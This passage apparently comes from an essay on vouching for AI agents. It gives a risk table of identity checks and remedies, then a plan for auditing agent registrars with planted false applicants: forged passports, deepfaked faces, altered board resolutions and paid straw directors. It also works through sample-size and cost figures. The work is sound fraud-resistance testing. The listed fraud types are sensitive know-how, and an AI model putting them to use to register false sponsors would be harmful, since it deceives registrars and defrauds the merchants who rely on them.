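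| Ana, high risk: hire of a €20,000 camper van | A name from a registrar with a published error rate, and Ana's own approval of the contract | A face check within the past year, and confirmation that day on a separate device | A deposit, and compensation from the registrar up to a set sum |
| Freight company, low risk: a €300 fuel bill | The company's identifier on file, and an agent key covered by its mandate | Status less than an hour old | The supplier bears the loss and stops supplying |
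| Freight company, high risk: €30,000 of tyres on credit | An identifier from an independent source, the board resolution, and a call to head office | The resolution and the officer's post confirmed that day | Escrow, or part of a bond reserved for the order |
| Customs ministry, low risk: a request for a packing list | An agent key listed in the official gazette | The current day's list | The importer has disclosed little |
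| Customs ministry, high risk: a demand for confidential contracts, or a hold on a container | The same key, and confirmation from a named official through the ministry's published number | Status at the time of the demand | An outside witness's copy of the log, and a claim against the state where the law allows one |

### Testing registrars with planted applicants

The best way to measure how many false sponsors pass is to send some. An independent tester could do this for a regulator, or for a group of banks and marketplaces, roughly as follows:

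1. The registrar agrees to the tests in advance but doesn't know when they will happen. The tester gets legal permission, since submitting false identity information is often a crime.
2. The tester prepares five kinds of false applicant: forged passports, deepfaked faces, companies with names copied from well-known ones, altered board resolutions, and real people whom the tester pays to act as straws.
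3. The tester mixes in honest applicants, including some with worn passports, unusual names or poor cameras, to measure how often the registrar wrongly rejects people.
4. The applications arrive at random times over several months. Some applicants offer to pay extra for quick approval.
5. Rejected applicants try again, up to seven times, and use whatever they learned from the rejection.
6. Successful ones register as many test agents as the registrar allows. The tester records how long the registrar takes to notice, then reports a key as stolen and times the revocation.
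7. The tester publishes the results for each kind of attack, and the registrar removes the false entries.

The test agents should deal only with shops in the test, so that no real dealer ships tyres to a fictitious company. The tester should also give the regulator a sealed list of the false entries beforehand, in case one of them leads to a police investigation. The shell-company researchers took similar care. According to Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013), in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*, they had clearance from a university review board and left at least three months between approaches to the same firm to avoid detection.

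The number of test applicants determines what the test can establish. If a registrar stops 59 forged passports out of 59, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such forgeries would pass. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1% would pass requires 299 forgeries, all of them stopped. Testing all five kinds with 59 applicants each would take 295 applicants and, at €200 each, cost €59,000. For a registrar that handles 10,000 applications, that is €5.90 per application. Small registrars could share testers, but each should get its own result, because an average would hide the careless registrars that swindlers look for.

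The straws need separate treatment because their documents are genuine. Most will pass the initial check, which wouldn't mean that the staff were careless. The useful measurements are whether an interviewer notices that a "director" can't explain the business, and how many agents a straw can register before somebody asks questions.

A registrar that knows which forgeries to expect will train its staff to spot only those, so the tester should change the methods for each test and include at least one that nobody has used on that registrar before.
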